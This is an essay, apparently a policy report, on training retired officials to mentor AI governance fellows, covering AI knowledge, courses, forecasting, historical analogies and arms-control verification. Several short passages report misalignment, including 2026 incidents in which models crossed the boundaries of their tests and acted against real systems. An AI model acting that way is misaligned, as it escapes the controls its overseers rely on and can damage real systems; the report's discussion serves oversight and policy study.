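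Outsiders' knowledge of AI goes out of date fastest on agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions, such as searching the web or writing and running code, with little supervision. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, reported that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. By December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The two descriptions don't measure quite the same thing, but a mentor who carefully read the best summary available in February 2026 would now badly underrate agents.

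Claims about AI's weaknesses also go out of date. The same paper reported that leading systems failed at simple tasks such as counting the objects in an image, and some of those failures have probably been fixed by now. Mentors need the habit of asking when someone last checked a claim about what AI can or can't do, not a memorized list of such claims.

The cost of developing a leading system from scratch has risen to hundreds of millions of dollars, while the price of using a model of any given ability has been falling by much more than half each year. A policy that works only while a few rich companies have some capability may therefore not work for long. The mentor can leave the price figures to the fellow and ask how many years the capability has to stay limited to those companies for the policy to work.

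AI developers hold most of the important information and have commercial reasons to keep it private. A fellow's memo will often rest on a company's account of its own product, which outsiders may be unable to check. Several survey respondents worried that this lets companies shape policy. A mentor should be able to spot a claim that depends entirely on a company's word and tell the fellow to disclose that.

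The hardest subject is misalignment, when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems could not yet permanently escape human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. In July and August, AI companies and a government testing body disclosed several incidents in which models had crossed the boundaries of their tests and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues ask how outsiders can distinguish misalignment from the effects of badly written test instructions.

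Practitioners disagree widely about whether AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The median survey respondent put the chance at 33%, but the middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%. Mentors don't need to choose a number, but they do need to know how much informed people disagree, so that they don't tell a fellow that the danger is certain or dismiss it as silly.

Mentors can leave almost everything else to the technical supervisor, including the internal design of models, the statistics of evaluations, chip engineering and forecasts of AI progress, which even specialists often get wrong.

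### Three programs for practitioners

Several organizations already teach AI to experienced policy people. The Institute for Security and Technology runs the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator with a $400,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation. The institute chose 26 members from over 100 applicants. Its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists members who brief senior generals on nuclear weapons, evaluate missile crews and develop monitoring technology for future arms control agreements.

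The accelerator began in March 2026 with activities planned until December, and members kept their jobs throughout. Its main event is a five-day bootcamp in the San Francisco Bay Area, where members meet AI developers and watch demonstrations of AI systems and methods for testing them. Monthly online seminars follow, along with "policy labs" in which small groups produce a tool or framework that policymakers could use. Sahil Shah, who leads the program, wants judgments about risk to reflect "how these systems actually behave in the real world". If the grant covers the whole cost, the program costs about $15,400 per member.

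The Council on Strategic Risks' *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* relied more on discussion and games. The council, a security policy institute in Washington, ran it with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The fellowship aimed to prepare mid-career national security professionals for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Fellows had six 90-minute meetings, half of them online, plus reading. The course began and ended with a scenario exercise, followed by a full day of matrix games, in which players propose moves and argue about whether they would succeed. The organizers described the fellowship as seven months long, but its dates, November 12, 2025 to July 16, 2026, span just over eight.

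GovAI offers much more reading. It used to advertise its US AI Policy Program as eight weeks long, but its website now gives 12 weeks, from early September to early December 2026. Participants spend two hours a week in an evening session and three hours preparing for it:

12 weeks × (2 + 3) hours = 60 hours

The GovAI program covers chips, energy, economic effects, national security, regulation and how developers build models, and participants can question a guest expert every week. To list the program on a resume, participants must attend nine of the 12 sessions, write a short memo or op-ed, and pass an interview exam. Neither of the other programs advertises an exam, so a recruiter learns more from seeing GovAI's program on a resume than from seeing either of the others.

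For an outside mentor, GovAI's topics most closely match the knowledge described above. The accelerator's demonstrations are probably better at correcting an outdated picture of AI, because it is hard to keep believing a model can't do something after watching it do so. The games seem less relevant because they give people practice at deciding quickly with poor information, which ministers need much more than reviewers of drafts do.

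Evidence that such games teach people about AI is also limited. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about possible AI futures, and believe it showed players how complex and uncertain AI governance is. This is the impression of the people who ran the game, which is weaker evidence than a test of what players learned.

None of the three programs has published results, and their participants don't appear to have published accounts of them. This isn't surprising for the accelerator and GovAI's autumn course, which are only now finishing, but the council's fellowship ended in July. For now, recruiters can compare the programs' hours and topics but not how much participants learned.

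All three programs train people for their own jobs rather than to mentor, and they tend to exclude retirees. IST wants people with near-term influence on policy, and the council's ideal candidate left school 10 to 15 years ago. GovAI takes government staff and people at think tanks who hope for a career in technology or national security policy. A negotiator who retired in 2015 would struggle to get into any of them, except perhaps GovAI's through a think tank affiliation. Online courses are easier to join. *The Algorithmic Edge*, from the Washington think tank SCSP, mentions short courses on AI for national security that SCSP launched with the teaching platform Coursera. None of these programs' outlines covers how to comment on a newcomer's draft, so whoever recruits the mentor has to teach that.

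### Whose view of AI the mentor learns

A short course could pass on one camp's assumptions along with the facts. The organizations that teach and fund this work overlap a good deal. FLI was the council's partner and supported IST's survey. It also paid for meetings on AI and global risks held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), as FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) acknowledges. In October 2025, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's Frontier Security Institute also offers policymakers a curriculum.

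The same people also appear repeatedly. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of the *International AI Safety Report*, also worked on the exercises described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Those exercises drew on the report to teach senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. This overlap isn't improper, and a small field has few teachers. But an official who takes two or three such courses may hear the same premises each time and mistake the repetition for independent confirmation.

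Premises are especially easy to overlook in a crisis game. One exercise from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, then signs that China might have achieved AGI. Players can debate how to respond, but the game gives them little reason to ask how likely the crisis was.

Short courses can change what powerful people do. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied a two-week economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of it. The study compared judges' decisions before and after the course, using all published opinions of the federal appeals courts and a million criminal sentencing decisions. Afterwards, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory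 agencies more often and gave harsher sentences. The organizers probably did not just pick judges who were already moving in that direction, because places went to whoever applied first and the course was popular with judges appointed by both parties.

The course's lecturers included Milton Friedman on the right and Paul Samuelson on the left, but according to a former director, Samuelson usually talked about personal investment. George Priest, who regularly taught on the course, said that "a liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous". A program that wants balance should therefore check what each speaker will talk about as well as their politics.

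The comparison is limited because the judges spent two full weeks on one subject, and some took advanced courses that may account for part of the effect. Some judges may also have changed their minds because they learned something true, so the change does not prove that the teaching was slanted. Nobody has measured whether an AI course changes the advice mentors give.

One reply to the worry is that rival courses exist. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* is an eight-week course for conservative policy professionals that takes two to three hours a week, plus a weekend retreat. Its sessions cover energy, competition with China, jobs, and the effects of AI on children and families. Its listed speakers include the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military. GovAI says it is committed to bipartisanship and mixes participants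 from different political backgrounds.

This reply works less well for disagreements about AI itself than for party politics. Both organizations start from the view that advanced AI will change a great deal, so participants could hear from both political parties and still never meet anyone who doubts it. Some of the survey's respondents did doubt current systems, complaining that companies' models fail badly in national security work. Specialists can also be more cautious than officials. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the health security adviser Melissa Hopkins, who noted at the survey's launch event that 70% of respondents thought AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. Hopkins finds less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked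 in laboratories.

Mentors who skip the course still have biases about AI, picked up from headlines, sales presentations and whatever AI tool they last used. A known slant in a course is easier to correct, because the program can name it and assign a good text from the other side. The slant also matters much less if a mentor only judges whether a memo would get past a department's lawyers than if the mentor helps choose the topic.

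### A preparation plan of about ten hours

Suppose a retired arms control negotiator has agreed to run a clinic for five fellows writing about international agreements on AI. She has never used an AI model for anything serious. The plan below is an untested suggestion.

| Activity | Hours |
|---|---|
| Try tasks with a current model | 3 |
| Read how developers make and test models, then discuss it with the technical supervisor | 1.5 |
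| Read parts of one system card | 1.5 |
| Read one evaluation report | 1.5 |
| Read one sceptical text | 1.5 |
| Comment on a practice memo and go through the comments with the supervisor | 1 |

She should begin with the model, because the reading makes more sense afterwards, and the program should pay for access to one of the strongest. These tasks start from what she already knows:

- Ask the model to explain a treaty article that she helped to negotiate, and check each sentence against the text.
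- Have an agent list every notification deadline in a long public treaty, with the article number for each. Time it, then check ten entries.
- Ask for a draft provision on inspecting data centers, followed by the objections that the other side's lawyers would raise.
- Tell the model that one of its correct answers is wrong, and see whether it gives way.

People notice mistakes most easily in their own subject, so a practitioner's first task with a model should come from her own field. It should show her both how fluent the model is and where it makes mistakes. She should save the prompts and answers. She should use only public documents, because anything she types into a commercial model goes to the company that runs it.

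The first chapter of the *International AI Safety Report* can serve as background reading because it explains how AI systems are trained and tested without assuming technical knowledge. The supervisor can then spend half an hour on what has changed since the report came out.

A system card is a developer's published account of a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It often runs to more than 100 pages, so an arms control negotiator preparing to mentor newcomers should read only the summary and the parts on dangerous capabilities and misalignment. As she reads, she can mark every statement that only the developer could verify. Negotiators have plenty of practice at this kind of reading from studying the other side's declarations.

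The evaluation report a mentor reads should come from someone other than the developer. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, published a report in August 2026 on one of that summer's incidents. Anthropic had published its own account of three incidents a few days earlier. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that the companies' and the institute's disclosures varied a lot in detail and rigor, so the mentor could compare two of them and list what each leaves out.

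*AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a good choice for the sceptical text. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Both also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which shows that sceptics and worriers can agree on a fair amount of evidence. Because the essay predates the advances of 2026, practitioners should separate the arguments that depend on what models could do in 2025 from those about how slowly institutions adopt new tools, which have probably aged better.

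The practice memo can resemble the sample draft used in screening, but with an added claim about AI that is true and sounds implausible. The mentor passes if she marks that claim for checking instead of deleting it. If she confidently corrects it, she needs to talk with the supervisor again before she meets any fellows.

The ten hours of preparation cost $1,500 at the $150 an hour suggested earlier for mentors. They take about an hour and a half of the supervisor's time, and the supervisor could teach three former officials together. Ten hours should be enough for running a clinic or reviewing drafts. A second supervisor would do better with something like GovAI's 60 hours, and a primary supervisor needs more than any of these courses provides.

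She should then spend an hour or two every three or four months updating her knowledge. She can run her saved prompts on the newest model, compare the answers with the old ones, read the summary of a recent system card and ask the supervisor what else has changed. The best time to do this is just before each new group of fellows arrives, because preparation can go out of date quickly. IST's survey closed on July 15, 2026, and OpenAI disclosed the first of the summer's incidents on July 21. By August 6, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the press had reported more. A mentor who finished preparing on the day the survey closed would have been out of date within a week on what agents do when a test goes wrong.

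## Sorting a mentor's advice and testing the analogies in it

Ten hours of preparation can teach a former official roughly how developers build and test AI models, but it doesn't make all of the official's advice equally good. Suppose a mentor writes three comments beside a fellow's proposal for inspecting data centers:

- "Show this to the department's lawyers before anyone else, or they will sit on it."
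- "Companies never accept inspectors until there has been an accident."
- "You have time, because no model will be dangerous enough to need this before 2031."

The comment about lawyers is craft knowledge, the one about accidents is a causal claim about how institutions behave, and the one about 2031 is a prediction about AI. In 30 years in government, the mentor may have tested the advice about lawyers hundreds of times, tested the claim about accidents in a handful of cases, and never tested the prediction. The mentor will probably sound equally confident about all three, so the newcomer has to sort them.

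| Kind of advice | The mentor's practice | What the newcomer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Craft knowledge | Hundreds of attempts, with results in days | Follow it, unless the office has changed |
| Causal claim about institutions | A few cases, each with several possible causes | Ask which cases, and look for exceptions |
| Prediction about AI | Usually none | Check it with the technical supervisor, and plan for it to be wrong |

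Some advice is hard to sort. "The committee won't take this up before the summer" is a prediction, but a mentor who has watched the committee's calendar for ten years has had plenty of practice at making such predictions. The newcomer should give more weight to how often the mentor has been able to find out whether similar comments were right than to whether the comment is worded as a prediction.

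### When experience produces good judgment

The psychologists Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman spent much of their careers on opposite sides of the debate over expert intuition. Klein studied fire commanders, who often think of only one plan and are usually right. Kahneman studied the errors that intuition produces, even in trained statisticians. They spent several years trying to work out when professionals' intuitions deserve trust, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) reports that they agreed on most of the question.

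They set two conditions: the environment must be regular enough that observable signs reliably indicate what happens next, and the person must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A burning building usually shows some warning signs before it collapses, and a commander who has attended many fires has had the chance to learn them. Stock prices give no such warning, so a trader's experience picking stocks is worth much less.

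Most professionals meet these conditions in only some of their work, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein discuss a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found real expertise among accountants, test pilots and livestock judges, but poor performance among court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Quite a few potential mentors are former intelligence analysts, who may be excellent at writing a page that a busy minister will read but poor at predicting what a foreign government will do.

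Asking mentors how sure they are helps very little. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but the feeling persisted. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, even when it is scanty and poor. It is more useful to ask, "How many times have you seen this, and how soon did you find out whether you were right?"

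### Clearing memos and bargaining over treaties

Clearing a memo nearly meets both conditions, because feedback is quick and the same offices raise the same kinds of objection year after year. A newcomer should usually follow a mentor's advice on clearance even when the mentor can't explain it.

One exception is what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called a wicked environment, where feedback teaches the wrong lesson. His example is an early 20th-century physician who often predicted which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. Senior officials face a milder version. Their memos may clear quickly because nobody wants to object to a senior official, and they may conclude that they write good memos. A fellow with no rank who copies the style could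 meet objections the mentor never did, so it is worth asking what worked when the mentor was junior.

Experts often can't say what they know when asked directly. Researchers studied nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but who at first could not describe how. When the researchers asked about particular babies, the nurses described a range of signs, some not yet in the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then turned the results into a course for new nurses. A fellow can use the same method by asking a mentor about a particular case. "What was the last memo that came back to you, who objected, and what did you change?" may draw out something the mentor has never put into words, while "How do I get a memo cleared?" will produce platitudes.

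Treaty bargaining meets the conditions only in part. Negotiators propose wording and see the other side's reaction, often the same week, so over several years they can become very good at judging which phrases will cause trouble. They get much less practice at judging whole treaties, because treaties like START take so long that few people see even one from beginning to end. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because good play reliably improves the odds, even though any single hand may lose. But a serious poker player learns from thousands of hands, far more than the number of treaties a negotiator completes.

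A fellow should therefore trust a negotiator much more on the wording of an inspection clause than on why the other side signed. "They gave in because we walked out" may be true, but the other side may instead have signed because its economy was failing or a new leader wanted a success. The fellow can ask what else changed that month, then ask someone else who was there, preferably from the other delegation. If the accounts differ, the fellow learns that the causal claim is weak before building a memo on it.

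Causal claims are still worth collecting. A former official who says that companies accept inspectors only after accidents can probably name three or four cases that would take a newcomer days to find. The newcomer should then look for a company that accepted inspectors without an accident, and for an accident that didn't lead companies to accept them.

### Predictions about AI

Predictions about AI are the least reliable advice an outside mentor can give. The best-known evidence on expert forecasting comes from politics. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going, and wondered what "expert" meant. Tetlock went on to collect more than 80,000 estimates from 284 experts of the probability of specific political and economic outcomes.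 *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compares these estimates with what happened. The experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained people who read newspapers, though experts who drew on many ideas did somewhat better than those who explained everything with one big idea.

Kahneman and Klein think experts fail to forecast large historical developments many years ahead because the developments are too complex, not because the experts are at fault. AI progress is more regular in one respect, since scores on many tests have followed trends for years at a time. Even so, people who study those trends have often been wrong.

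In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

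Some forecasts of AI progress were far too cautious. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when Todd wrote. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. They had reached 94% by September.

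Forecasts over a single year look better. In a survey covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for the 2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

People can also expect AI to progress faster than it does. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described extremely fast progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, by its quantitative measures, AI had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later revised that figure to about 75%.

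Todd's results are a good reason to distrust a retired official's feeling that a capability is ten years away. If people who follow AI for a living underestimated the pace of progress, someone who has read about it only briefly is unlikely to do better. The results don't show that company leaders are reliable forecasters, because they sell AI and one period of fast progress would make any optimist look accurate. The many forecasts are also less independent than they seem, because they all missed the same acceleration.

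Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, a kind of delay that former officials understand well. The instinct that everything takes longer than people say seems to be right about how fast agencies and firms change, but wrong about what models can do. A fellow who hears "that's years away" should ask whether the mentor means institutional change or model capabilities.

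Simple rules may also beat intuition here. Kahneman and Klein cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical formulas. The formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in eight, with no real difference in the other 65. Extending the trend in recent benchmark scores is a mechanical formula too, and probably a better guide to next year than anybody's hunch. But somebody still has to choose which trend to extend. Todd's early forecasts predicted progress that was too slow, largely because he compromised between the trend since 2024 and the slower one before it.

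A mentor's prediction is most useful as an assumption to test. If the mentor expects a capability in five years, the fellow can reread the proposal assuming the capability arrives in 18 months, and then assuming it takes ten years. A recommendation that holds up in both cases doesn't depend on the forecast, but one that fails at 18 months needs a fallback, and the memo should probably say so on its first page.

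### How a past case comes to mind

An analogy usually contains more than one kind of advice. A mentor who says that AI is like early aviation is recalling a past case, claiming to know why it turned out that way, and often predicting that AI will go the same way. Psychologists have studied how people find and use such comparisons.

Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, gave students a medical puzzle. A doctor has to destroy a stomach tumor with rays, but rays strong enough to do it will also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through. The best answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumor. Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The roads to it are mined, and only small groups can pass safely, so he splits his army up and sends each group along a different road at the same time.

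In one experiment, the researchers told students that the story might help. Of the 47 who read about the attack, 76% found at least part of the answer, compared with 8% of the 50 who read no story. Another group read a story with the same fortress and roads but a different problem, in which the general splits his army in the same way to put on a parade. In that group, 49% found the answer.

In a later experiment, 27 students memorized the attack story and two irrelevant ones before they saw the puzzle. Eleven of the 12 who got a hint that one of the stories might help solved it, compared with three of the 15 who got no hint, although both groups remembered the story equally well. Pedone (2001) gives rounder figures for such experiments: about 10% of people solve the puzzle with no story, about 30% with a story but no hint, and roughly another 50% once they get the hint.

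This is a good argument for having mentors. A fellow may have read about the right precedent in a university course and never think of it while writing about AI. A mentor who says "look at how they did this for aviation" can give that hint in ten seconds, and it may help more than an hour of general discussion.

A hint can also narrow a person's thinking. Students who read the attack story proposed 1.17 other solutions on average, compared with 2.12 among those who read no story. They may simply have stopped looking once they had a good answer, which is sensible when the answer is right. In policy, nobody can look up the right answer, so fellows should write down their own options before a mentor suggests a case.

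A bad comparison can suggest a bad solution, too. In another of the experiments, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Some proposed sending small groups one after another down the same road. Of those students, 42% then suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the rest. This doesn't work, because the rays still harm the healthy tissue as much as the tumor. (The students were writing down every idea they had, so some may not have believed in it.)

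Gick and Holyoak warn against generalizing broadly from one puzzle and a few stories. Their participants were students, not officials, and the researchers wrote the attack story to fit the puzzle. A mentor's case may not fit the AI governance problem so closely.

People also tend to think of the wrong cases. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices often borrow from worked examples within a subject such as statistics, but much less often apply a solution unprompted to a subject that looks different. This is a problem because, in the psychologist Dedre Gentner's 1983 theory, an analogy is good when the relations between things carry over, whatever the things look like. For example, the old picture of the atom compares electrons circling a nucleus to planets circling the sun, and the sun's color is irrelevant to the comparison.

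Gentner and her colleagues later had people read a set of stories and come back about a week later to read new ones. The new stories mostly reminded them of old ones with similar characters and settings. But when the same people judged which pairs matched best, they preferred pairs with the same underlying plot. So people can recognize a sound comparison, but they tend to remember superficial ones. A mentor from arms control will naturally think of weapons, even when the closest match to the fellow's problem is a dispute about bank supervision.

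Officials deciding whether to go to war did no better, according to the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. For *Analogies at War* (1992), he used declassified records and interviews to study how President Lyndon Johnson's administration decided in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send in ground troops. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, with the Munich agreement of 1938 and with France's defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argues that these comparisons shaped the decision and were not just excuses for it. Korea mattered most, because it suggested that the United States could stop an attack from the north, but also that too much force would bring China into the war, as it had in 1950. That helps explain why the administration chose gradual escalation over harsher options.

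Khong found that officials tended to choose analogies for their superficial similarities and then keep them despite contrary evidence. He studied only one war, and records of what officials said can't fully show what moved them, but the pattern is consistent with the laboratory studies.

At least one senior official tested the comparison in writing. In October 1964 George Ball, the under secretary of state, set out how Vietnam differed from Korea. In Korea, the United States had fought under a United Nations mandate, beside a stable South Korean government, against an open invasion. Ball pointed out that it had none of these advantages in Vietnam, but he lost the argument.

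### The analogy check, step by step

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught a course at Harvard on how officials can use history better, and published their method in *Thinking in Time* (1986). The website The Good Men Project describes it as a process for slowing down thinking and checking for biases. An analogy check is a written version of it for AI governance:

1. Write down the decision, who will make it and by when.
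2. Sort what people believe about the present situation into what is known, what is unclear and what they merely presume.
3. List the likenesses and differences between the past case and the present one.
4. Go back over the options and the presumptions with those lists in hand.
5. For each difference, ask whether it would reverse the conclusion, and mark the ones that would.

The last step, asking which difference would reverse the conclusion, is not part of Neustadt and May's method. It is worth adding because any two cases differ in countless ways, so a long list of differences proves very little. Critics of an analogy can always find another difference, which its defenders can call minor. To answer the question, both sides have to say what the conclusion depends on.

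### Swine flu in 1976

One of Neustadt and May's cases shows how the steps work. In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army camp in New Jersey, began falling ill with flu. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Laboratories found that he and several others had swine flu, a type that experts thought had caused the 1918 pandemic. That pandemic killed some 20 million people worldwide, including about 500,000 Americans.

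Scientific advisers to the government's Center for Disease Control met on March 10. They had to decide quickly, because manufacturers grow flu vaccine in eggs and need months to make it. On that day, the second step would have looked something like this:

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 soldiers had fallen ill, and one had died | Whether the virus would spread | A new type of flu virus always leads to a pandemic |
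| Blood tests suggested up to 500 infections at the camp | How severe it would be | Pandemics come about every 11 years |
| Searches had found no human outbreak anywhere else | Why another flu strain had crowded it out at the camp | Vaccinating nearly everyone would do little harm |
| Most people under 50 had no specific immunity | | |

The comparison with 1918 had real likenesses. The virus seemed to be of the same type, it passed from person to person, and young adults, who had died in unusual numbers in 1918, were again unprotected. There were also several differences:

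- The 1918 virus had spread around the world, while this one had not been found outside one camp.
- Many victims in 1918 died of bacterial pneumonia, which doctors in 1976 could treat with antibiotics.
- Swine flu had been mild when it last circulated among people, in the 1920s.
- In 1976 there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season.

For the last step, it helps to separate the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to give it to nearly everyone at once. Antibiotics would have made a pandemic less deadly, but they would not have reversed either decision. The lack of spread was more important. It did not justify stopping production, because waiting for proof would have left the country without a vaccine. But it was a good reason to store the vaccine until another outbreak appeared, unless vaccinating people would then take too long to keep ahead of the virus. The case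 for immediate vaccination therefore rested largely on how fast the country could deliver the shots, which officials could have tried to estimate.

One adviser, Russell Alexander, suggested something very close to this. He wanted the government to consider making the vaccine and holding it until a pandemic was clearly under way. He also asked what information would make the group change its mind, and got no real answer. Alexander was mild and didn't press his points, and some colleagues later remembered only vaguely that someone had mentioned stockpiling. Neustadt and May turned his question into a general test: which new facts, available by when, would make you change course?

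Most of the advisers later said they had privately put the chance of a pandemic at between 2% and 20%, but nobody debated the numbers at the meeting. A 2% chance of 500,000 deaths is an expected loss of 10,000 lives, so making a vaccine was easy to defend. Going straight on to mass vaccination was harder to defend, but the memory of 1918 made it easy to miss the difference.

President Gerald Ford announced the vaccination program two weeks later. According to *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, the disease never reappeared, and health authorities lost credibility. Officials withheld the remaining vaccine after linking it to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which often paralyzes people and sometimes kills them.

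The advisers could not have learned from any check on March 10 that the virus would disappear, and their fear wasn't foolish just because it luckily did. Anyone who fills in the table today knows what happened, which makes the right difference too easy to pick out. A fair test requires doing the check before the outcome is known, then dating and keeping it.

In a mentorship, the fellow and the technical supervisor can list what is known, unclear and presumed about AI, and the outside mentor can supply the history. Any forecast of AI progress should be listed under "presumed", with a date. The mentor should then name a second past case, ideally one that ended differently, because people who have only one case find it hard to see what was unusual about it. One page is enough for the whole check, and a fellow who writes five has probably skipped the last step.

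### Whether to drop analogies altogether

Some people would rather keep historical comparisons out of AI policy entirely. Critics of the nuclear weapons comparison, for example, point out that AI is general-purpose, digital, hard to detect, developed by private companies and quick to change. If an analogy needs this many qualifications, a fellow might do better to study AI directly.

Some of the best support for this worry comes from the legal scholar Matthijs Maas. His 2023 literature review, *AI is Like…*, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes cases in which the choice of analogy affected how lawmakers and courts handled internet and AI questions. People who call AI a tool tend to look for a careless user, while those who call it an agent start asking what it might do by itself. The choice of analogy can therefore sway a policy argument before anyone has offered evidence. Maas warns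 against using analogies without reflection, but he does not ask people to give them up.

Giving up analogies is also hard, because people who reject one comparison usually rely on another. Nobody has counted how often this happens, but examples are easy to find. Economists built the category "general-purpose technology" from cases such as steam engines and electricity, so a critic who puts AI in that category is comparing it with those cases. *AI as Normal Technology* rejects the idea of a sudden break but relies on the comparison with electricity. Even the claim that AI has no precedent depends on comparing it with earlier technologies and finding none close enough.

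An analogy can also be useful when the two cases are not closely alike. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Some take concepts from it to describe how rivals behave, some use it to warn about policies that failed, and some use it to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. A fellow who can explain why a policy that worked in the past would fail for AI has learned from the differences between the cases.

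This is decent evidence that such uses exist, but not that they lead to better policy. Hatz included only works that draw on the nuclear case in some depth, so people who had tried the comparison and found it useless were unlikely to appear. Making ambitious proposals discussable is not always a benefit, because some of them are bad.

Using several comparisons at once gives each less influence. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with nuclear technology for its risks, with the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work, and with earlier waves of computing for how it spreads. The nuclear comparison points to safety controls, the industrial one to retraining and competition policy, and the computing one to plans for a market with few producers and many users. Using all three is better than relying on one, but they can't tell a fellow on a deadline which comparison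 fits the decision at hand.

Many questions need no analogy. Whether an agency has the authority to inspect a data center depends on the statute, and whether inspectors could detect a hidden training run depends on engineering. A fellow should answer such questions directly and use analogies for questions where direct evidence is limited, such as how rival governments would react to an inspection regime that doesn't exist yet.

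Before sending a memo, the fellow can delete every historical comparison and check whether the argument still holds. If it does, the comparisons were illustrations, and the fellow can put one back to help the reader. If it doesn't, the memo depends on the analogy, and the fellow should attach the analogy check or find better evidence. Ball's experience suggests that even a good list of differences may not persuade people who have already made up their minds, but a fellow is usually writing before anyone important has decided.

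## Learning from arms control mentors

Arms control mentors know how to write limits that suspicious rivals can check, and much of that skill applies to AI. Their judgment about which institutions and threats to imitate is less reliable, because a trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and the computing power needed to train one of a given ability falls every year. Plutonium, by contrast, is rare and radioactive, and the amount needed for a bomb hardly changes.

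### Questions and methods worth borrowing

If a fellow drafted an agreement that forbids "dangerous training runs," a former inspector would probably ask which violation matters most and how soon someone has to notice it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the IAEA answers both questions for nuclear material. The violation that matters most is diverting enough material for one bomb, which the agency puts at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors typically visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they notice a diversion before the state can finish a weapon.

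The fellow can do the same for AI. If a forbidden training run takes 90 days, a yearly inspection might find it nine months after the developer finished the model and copied it elsewhere. Inspectors would have to visit at least monthly, or leave behind equipment that records continuously.

Nuclear inspectors also have long experience confirming one fact without learning others. Under New START, the country that owned a missile opened its front end but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the warheads without seeing their design. Under two earlier treaties, monitors lived beside a few missile plants and checked what came out, but never went in. The INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated intermediate-range missiles, and its inspectors had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They used a detector that measured neutrons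 from the warheads, according to Fujimoto and Benz (2026) in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*.

AI inspectors have no equivalent of the neutron detectors used in arms control. Fujimoto and Benz note that no physical measurement can show in advance whether a model will cause harm. A fellow therefore has to find facts that inspectors can measure, such as how many chips a site holds and how much power they draw, and base the rule on them.

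Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take this approach. Drawing on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, they describe six layers of verification for AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months:

- security features inside the chips, which could log what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that record power use and similar signals
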